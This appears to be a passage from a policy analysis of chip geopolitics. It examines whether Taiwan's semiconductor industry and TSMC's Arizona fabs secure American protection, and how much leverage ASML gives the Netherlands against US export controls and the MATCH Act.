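Lyle Goldstein shares McCallion's conclusion and also fears that TSMC's newer investment in the United States could draw the country into a war. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) welcomes the company's American factories but writes that the investment "may come to seem like a large bribe" to secure American protection. He thinks guarding TSMC's plants in Taiwan can't justify American intervention.

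### A commitment older than the chips

The United States was protecting Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips. In 1950, at the start of the Korean War, it intervened and forestalled a Chinese invasion. An American company opened Taiwan's first semiconductor plant in 1966 to do simple assembly, and TSMC was founded in 1987. Kharis Templeman and Oriana Skylar Mastro recount this history in a chapter of Diamond, Ellis and Schell's *Silicon Triangle*, a book from the Hoover Institution. They argue that America's interest in Taiwan predates the island's chip companies and will outlast any particular supply chain.

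The Taipei Times opinion article *There is no such thing as a "silicon shield"* (2025) attributes American support entirely to geography. It argues that Taiwan would hold immense strategic importance for the United States "even with the GDP of Guam", and that democracy can't be the reason either, because Washington backed the island when it was a dictatorship. That history shows that neither chips nor democracy was necessary for American support in the Cold War. Both could still add to that support now, and the experiments suggest that both can affect public opinion.

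Templeman and Mastro see chips as a way to strengthen the existing American commitment to Taiwan. Interest in semiconductors has made American officials more willing to work with Taiwan, including on matters unrelated to chips. Templeman and Mastro want to use that interest to build lasting ties through joint research, student exchanges, weapons production in Taiwan and shared planning for supply disruptions. They warn against treating the relationship as a transaction, partly because Chinese commentators already tell Taiwanese people that Americans care only about the chips. Another chapter of the Hoover Institution book goes further and advises that access to chips should not be a significant motive for defending Taiwan.

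This claim is more modest than Addison's. Chips bring Taiwan attention and contacts, which may make American help somewhat more likely. That effect would be hard to measure, and even harder for Beijing to observe, but unlike the effect of dependence alone, it could continue after the United States finds another supplier.

### Washington moves production home

Two American presidents have tried to find another supplier. Joe Biden's CHIPS Act offered subsidies for new fabs, and Donald Trump has relied more on tariffs. TSMC first committed $65 billion to Arizona, then added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives the total as $265 billion for 12 chipmaking and packaging facilities.

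TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, announced a further $100 billion on 4 December 2026, when construction began on the fifth Arizona fab. That would bring the total to $365 billion, but EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) notes that formal statements by TSMC and the American government still put it at $265 billion. AiSeek's *TSMC adds $100 billion to Arizona plans* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the lower figure and has no schedule for reaching it, so Wei may have been repeating July's pledge. Most of this money has yet to be spent. According to the Stimson Center, only one of the six fabs then planned was operating in May 2026, although its yields were reportedly high.

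In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips that Americans need. He argued that the United States could hardly protect Taiwan if it could not get chips without the island. Taiwan's chief negotiator, Cheng Li-chiun, said that her team had never agreed to such a split and would not. Addison expected American dependence on Taiwan to make the United States fight, whereas Lutnick presented it as an obstacle to fighting.

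According to The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026), Lutnick said at the December ceremony that American plants met less than 2% of the country's demand for cutting-edge chips when Trump's second term began in January 2025. He said the share was on its way to 40% and then 50%. With so few fabs finished, it is probably still far from those targets.

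Lutnick's percentages are shares of American demand, while TrendForce forecasts that the United States will have about 28% of the world's advanced chip capacity in 2030, against 55% for Taiwan. The two may be roughly compatible. American customers provided 64% of TSMC's revenue in 2021, and if they bought the same share of the world's advanced chips, 40% of their demand would be $0.40 \times 0.64$, or about 26% of world output. According to ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026), Trump has spoken of capturing 50% of the global chip market, which would be a much larger shift.

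Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, answered Trump by pointing to the 16 fabs and advanced packaging plants that TSMC plans in Taiwan. He said American capacity was unlikely to match that (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). If TrendForce's forecast holds, he is right at least until 2030. Even if Lutnick reaches 50%, half of the advanced chips Americans use would still come from abroad, most of them probably from Taiwan.

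### Do the Arizona plants weaken the shield?

If the United States would defend Taiwan only because it needs the chips, every new fab in Arizona makes Taiwan less safe. Vivek Ramaswamy, who was running for the Republican presidential nomination in 2023, proposed that the United States firmly commit to defending Taiwan, but only until it no longer needed Taiwan's semiconductors, which he expected by 2028. Templeman and Mastro note that moving production could unintentionally signal a lack of interest in Taiwan's safety and so weaken deterrence.

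The Stimson Center expects the new investment to tie the countries together instead, because Arizona won't be able to make enough chips for American AI companies for years to come, and joint projects give both sides more to lose. But it reports that Washington's forceful approach has made Taiwanese people trust the United States less. In another article, it argues that talk of abandoning Taiwan once production has moved undermines pro-American politicians there and helps their pro-Beijing rivals.

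The experiments by Lin and colleagues support the idea that investment creates goodwill, since plants in the United States increased respondents' willingness to defend the country that built them. If only dependence mattered, the plants should have reduced that willingness. It is unclear how long such goodwill would last in a war. An attack on Taiwan would leave the Arizona fabs standing, so their presence gives Washington no direct reason to defend the island. That reason would have to come from what the fabs still need from Taiwan, such as TSMC's research engineers and each new generation of its technology.

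American dependence on Taiwan's chips will probably fall only a little in the next few years, because AI has increased demand for advanced chips and most of the planned Arizona plants haven't been built yet. It could fall further in the 2030s. If the Chinese government expects American interest in Taiwan to fade, it has some reason to wait, which might make an attack less likely now and more likely later.

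### Taiwan's limits on moving technology abroad

Taiwan tries to preserve American dependence by controlling which technology leaves the island. Its government has long limited the processes that Taiwanese companies may use in foreign plants, including TSMC's fab in Nanjing, China. In late 2025 officials described a stricter limit, known as N-2, which requires plants abroad to stay two generations behind the most advanced process in Taiwan. After TSMC's July 2026 pledge, the government promised to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

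The Taiwanese public may be willing to accept the economic costs of such a policy. Singer (2024) concludes in *Public Opinion and National Security*, an Oxford thesis, that citizens become more willing to bear economic costs when an adversary competes with them in technology. The thesis includes a survey of people in Taiwan about the silicon shield.

Taiwan may come into conflict with Washington over the new Arizona fab. Trump said in December that the fab would be the first to make 1.4-nanometre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC's Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026). TSMC plans to start mass-producing them in 2028. If Trump meant the first fab anywhere, his plan contradicts Taiwan's. If he meant the first in the United States, the fab could comply by waiting until factories in Taiwan were two generations ahead.

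The rule preserves Taiwan's technological lead better than it preserves American dependence, because it doesn't limit how many chips TSMC makes abroad. In a crisis, a United States with plenty of slightly older chips could keep most of its economy running, and the main losers would be the AI and smartphone companies that pay for the newest ones. Templeman and Mastro observe that Taiwan's government also has limited influence over TSMC's business decisions. When Trump pressed for more American production, Kung said he trusted Wei to handle the negotiations.

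### What Taiwan got in return

In the January 2026 trade agreement, Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to back them with $250 billion in credit guarantees. In exchange, Washington cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. It also offered relief from separate tariffs that it justifies on national security grounds, but only to companies that produce enough in the United States.

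Those terms are commercial. Later that month the two governments issued a joint statement on Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on securing the AI supply chain. Taiwan supported the declaration but did not sign it. The joint statement concerns economic security, and neither it nor the earlier document commits the United States to fight for Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 still governs the security relationship. It provides for American arms sales to Taiwan and leaves open whether American forces would defend it.

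Taiwan's chips therefore brought it mainly relief from tariffs that Washington had imposed or threatened. Washington may never have been willing to offer a public defence commitment, since that would overturn decades of deliberate ambiguity and infuriate Beijing. Taiwan could still gain informally, through the goodwill that Lin and colleagues detected or the influence that Goldstein fears.

Taiwan also had little freedom to refuse. TSMC earns most of its revenue from American customers and can't run its fabs without American equipment and software. In 2020, after Washington tightened its export controls, TSMC stopped supplying its second-largest customer, HiSilicon, the chip design arm of China's Huawei.

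## How much leverage ASML gives the Netherlands

TSMC's break with Huawei in 2020 fits a theory that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published in 2019. Their paper, *Weaponized Interdependence*, argues that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, which a state can use to watch its adversaries or cut them off. A state that hosts a hub can do this only if it also has legal authority over the hub and institutions that can write rules, check compliance and punish violations.

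One of their cases was SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Its headquarters are in Belgium, but the European Union, under strong American pressure, passed the sanctions that made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012. The Netherlands is better placed with ASML than Belgium was with SWIFT, because it issues the company's export licences itself. But the United States claims authority over many of the same machines.

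### Two holds on one company

An EUV machine fires a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum between extremely smooth mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. ASML needed about two decades and a large network of suppliers to turn this into a commercial product, and its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon never did. ASML also dominates the market for immersion DUV machines, although Nikon makes them too.

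China has no good substitute for either type. Its own lithography companies meet only about 1% of its needs, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* judges that China's tools for etching and depositing thin layers are at or near the level advanced chips require, but that its lithography tools are not.

Some of ASML's technology is American, however. The company built its EUV machines partly on research from American government laboratories, and its subsidiary Cymer develops and makes light sources in San Diego. If the US government stopped Cymer from exporting, ASML would struggle to finish its machines in the Netherlands. The US government can also restrict exports of the finished machines through the foreign direct product rule.

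### How Washington made TSMC drop Huawei

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over goods made abroad with American technology, software or components, as it did in the Huawei case.

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply it. TSMC could keep supplying Huawei because foreign products generally came under American control only if controlled American parts made up more than 25% of their value, and TSMC's Taiwanese chips were below that.

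In May 2020 the department changed the test from what a chip contained to how it was made. A foreign chip now needed an American licence if Huawei had designed it, if the fab used equipment derived from certain American technology, and if the manufacturer knew the chip was going to Huawei. Every advanced fab used such equipment. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last shipments by the deadline in mid-September, giving up a customer that had provided about 14% of its revenue in 2019. In August the department extended the rule to chips that other companies had designed, so Huawei could not buy those instead.

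Washington dealt with TSMC directly, so it did not need Taiwan's government to agree to any of this. TSMC had to weigh one customer against access to the American machines and software it needed to serve all the others, and it complied without being punished first.

### What The Hague conceded and what it kept

The first American request to the Netherlands concerned EUV machines. These were already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some 40 countries on goods with both civilian and military uses, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to export them. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) recounts that the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked the first sale to China at the last minute in 2019. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. It could still sell DUV machines, which Chinese chipmakers bought.

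After the United States restricted its own exports of chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it asked the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. From September 2023, the Dutch government required ASML to get a licence to export its newer immersion DUV machines. The rule did not name China or ban any exports outright, and it left out two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, which align successive layers of a chip less precisely.

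Washington closed that gap itself. In October 2023 it claimed control over exports of the two older models to advanced Chinese fabs, however little American content the machines had, but exempted machines that the exporting country had put on its own control list. In September 2024 the Netherlands regained the right to decide on these sales by adding both models, which it had earlier left out, to its list. ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington for permission to sell them.

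In December 2024 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. In April 2025 the Dutch government began to require licences for some measuring and inspection equipment. ASML expected no further effect on its business.

The freedom The Hague kept was worth a lot of money. According to IO+, Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese fabs. Engineers can make advanced chips with them by exposing each wafer several times. This is expensive and spoils more chips, but Huawei's Ascend AI processors are made this way. ASML is also still allowed to service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, while American toolmakers are not.

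### The MATCH Act

American politicians from both parties want to end these differences. The MATCH Act's sponsors complain that allied companies fill the orders American firms have to turn down (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). Their bill sets a deadline for allies to adopt American controls. If an ally misses it, the Commerce Department must impose the controls itself.

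The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), covers all immersion DUV machines, whereas the Dutch distinguished between them by precision in 2023. ASML could no longer sell these machines to any Chinese-owned fab, even one that makes only simple chips, but existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt. The bill also defines servicing to include software updates, training and remote troubleshooting.

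The fallback goes further than the rule that applied to TSMC. It covers foreign goods with any controlled American content, and goods containing chips that were presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost any modern machine contains such a chip. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has similar terms but refers to "positive incentives" for allies. Before imposing controls on a country, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy with it.

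Allies and American technology companies objected, and the bill's House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, soon offered a milder text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | House bill as introduced | Milder House text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt the controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
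| Sales of covered machines | Licence always denied | Licence normally denied |
| Servicing of machines in China | Licence always denied | Licence required |

Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) reports that this draft also dropped a countrywide ban on a type of etching tool made by the American company Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The draft kept the countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to BillTrack50.

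In June, Baumgartner offered much the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Its options for dealing with an ally that has not complied include removing existing licence exemptions for allied suppliers. Threatening to remove the exemption that the Netherlands won in 2024 could therefore become a way to put pressure on the Dutch.

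Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that by late August the MATCH Act was part of the Senate's version of the defence bill, although the White House and the technology industry opposed it. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other chip bills to the final version. No further approval was needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law if it stays in the bill.

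The terms under discussion in December combine parts of the two House texts. Faisal reports a 150-day deadline, as in the original text, but says ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission. That would still be a large change, because The Hague currently decides whether to allow such servicing.

### What a servicing ban would do

The servicing rules matter because lithography machines need constant maintenance. ASML keeps full-time staff at its customers' fabs to calibrate machines and replace parts. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think China's restricted tools would stop working within a year without this servicing.

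ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would stop suddenly. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese and could work for the fabs or local contractors. Spare parts would be harder to get, especially the lasers that produce the light, because they wear out, though the Chinese company RSLaser might be able to supply some. If the machines did fail, China could not replace them.

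Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but CSIS makes a similar point, that the United States loses leverage over China as its exports shrink. The same applies to the Netherlands, because a threat to withhold ASML's machines is weaker once China has lost access to them.

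### The Dutch response

Dutch officials object mainly to the United States deciding what ASML can export. In November the foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond a country's borders "unacceptable between partners", according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 26 November the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went much too far. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that he had lobbied against the bill in Washington in June, was now working closely with Brussels, and was preparing for the bill to pass.

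The European Union has taken his side. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should negotiate export controls rather than impose them on each other. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that, according to a senior European official, the White House answered the EU's concerns by calling the bill Congress's own initiative. The Dutch can bargain with an administration that also dislikes the bill, but not easily with a Congress that wants to limit what the administration can concede.

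ASML could survive the loss of its Chinese sales. It expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 27% in 2025, and demand for AI chips brought it record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. That is half the share expected from China in 2026, so the bank apparently expects ASML to keep some of its Chinese business or expects that business to shrink anyway. IO+ mentions a worst case of $9 billion in lost sales.

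China could also hurt the Netherlands by restricting exports of raw materials. According to IO+, China issued decrees this year under which foreign companies risk severe punishment if they back out of a contract because of another country's sanctions. ASML might then be unable to obey both American and Chinese law.

### Bargaining or carrying out American policy?

The history of Dutch controls can support the view that the Netherlands has a fair amount of influence. The Dutch government followed the American controls of October 2022 eleven months later, with a narrower rule, and waited another year before adding the older machines. Four years after the American controls, it still lets ASML service Chinese fabs that American companies may not enter. It also won an exemption in 2024. The Netherlands would probably have got less if it had no leverage.

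The less flattering view is that every change has gone the way Washington wanted. IO+ reports that Dutch critics accuse their government of letting itself be pushed around, even though ASML is Europe's strongest geopolitical lever. They point out that Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The Dutch government has no comparable deal to make up for ASML's lost sales.

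The Dutch government has its own security reasons for keeping advanced chips from China's military, so its agreement with Washington does not by itself show how much leverage it has. Its influence is easier to judge where the two governments disagreed, as they did over older DUV machines and servicing. The Dutch gave in on the older machines once the United States had claimed control over them anyway. They have held out so far on servicing, but the MATCH Act may soon override their position. The bill has been softened, but this is weak evidence of Dutch influence because American companies were also lobbying for changes and the clause that matters most to ASML survived.

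The Netherlands can impose export controls beyond those in the Wassenaar Arrangement on its own, but it needs a legal justification and has to bear any Chinese retaliation. Its 2023 rule was a national measure, which EU law permits on grounds of public security. CSIS offers another explanation for Dutch caution, that the Netherlands and Japan cannot impose such controls alone, but this is too strong.

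The Netherlands could also refuse to comply. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk uses this case to show the risks of coercing allies, but notes that the pipeline mattered more to Europe's security than sales to China do now.

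The United States would have trouble punishing ASML severely. Cutting the company off from American parts would also stop deliveries to Intel and to TSMC's new fabs in Arizona, which Washington wants to fill. But ASML's managers would have to risk the company on the assumption that this would deter Washington. TSMC wasn't willing to take that kind of risk in 2020, even though American companies relied on its chips. If the Dutch government ordered ASML to keep servicing Chinese fabs, the company would have to defy either The Hague or Washington, and Washington could do it far more harm.

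### Two attempts to act alone

Taiwan tried to use its chip exports to put pressure on South Africa in September 2025. South Africa, which recognises Beijing, had been demanding that Taiwan move its representative office out of the capital, Pretoria. Taiwan announced that exports of 47 products to South Africa, including chips, would need prior approval. South Africa asked for talks, and Taiwan suspended the measure two days after announcing it, before it had taken effect.

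Taiwan had the legal power and an agency to carry out the threat. The threat got South Africa's attention but did not make it drop its demand at the time. South Africa buys few chips directly from Taiwan, and most of those it uses probably arrive inside phones and computers assembled elsewhere, which the restriction would not have stopped. Taiwan also risked little by making the threat. It has never tried anything similar against China, a far larger customer that could retaliate.

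China retaliated against the Netherlands that same autumn in a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take the power to block or reverse the company's decisions, because he feared that its technology and production would move to China. A Dutch court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive.

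Within days China stopped exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of the company's chips. Carmakers ran short, and Honda had to shut down production in Mexico. China relaxed the ban only after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. China had authority over the packaging that carmakers depended on, even though the Dutch government had legal authority over the company's headquarters.

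Even the Dutch intervention in Nexperia was partly a response to American pressure, according to CSIS. An American rule would have extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses they owned, which threatened Nexperia because its owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List. American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption.

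Taiwan is strengthening its export controls with a 2026 plan to make illegal exports of AI chips to China a crime. Prosecutors could then act against smugglers under Taiwanese law without waiting for Washington. But the plan, like most Dutch controls, is weak evidence of independence because the United States also wants these exports stopped. Washington still allows Nvidia's H200 processors, which are a generation behind its Blackwell chips, into China case by case, and blocking a shipment the Americans had approved would be much harder for Taiwan.
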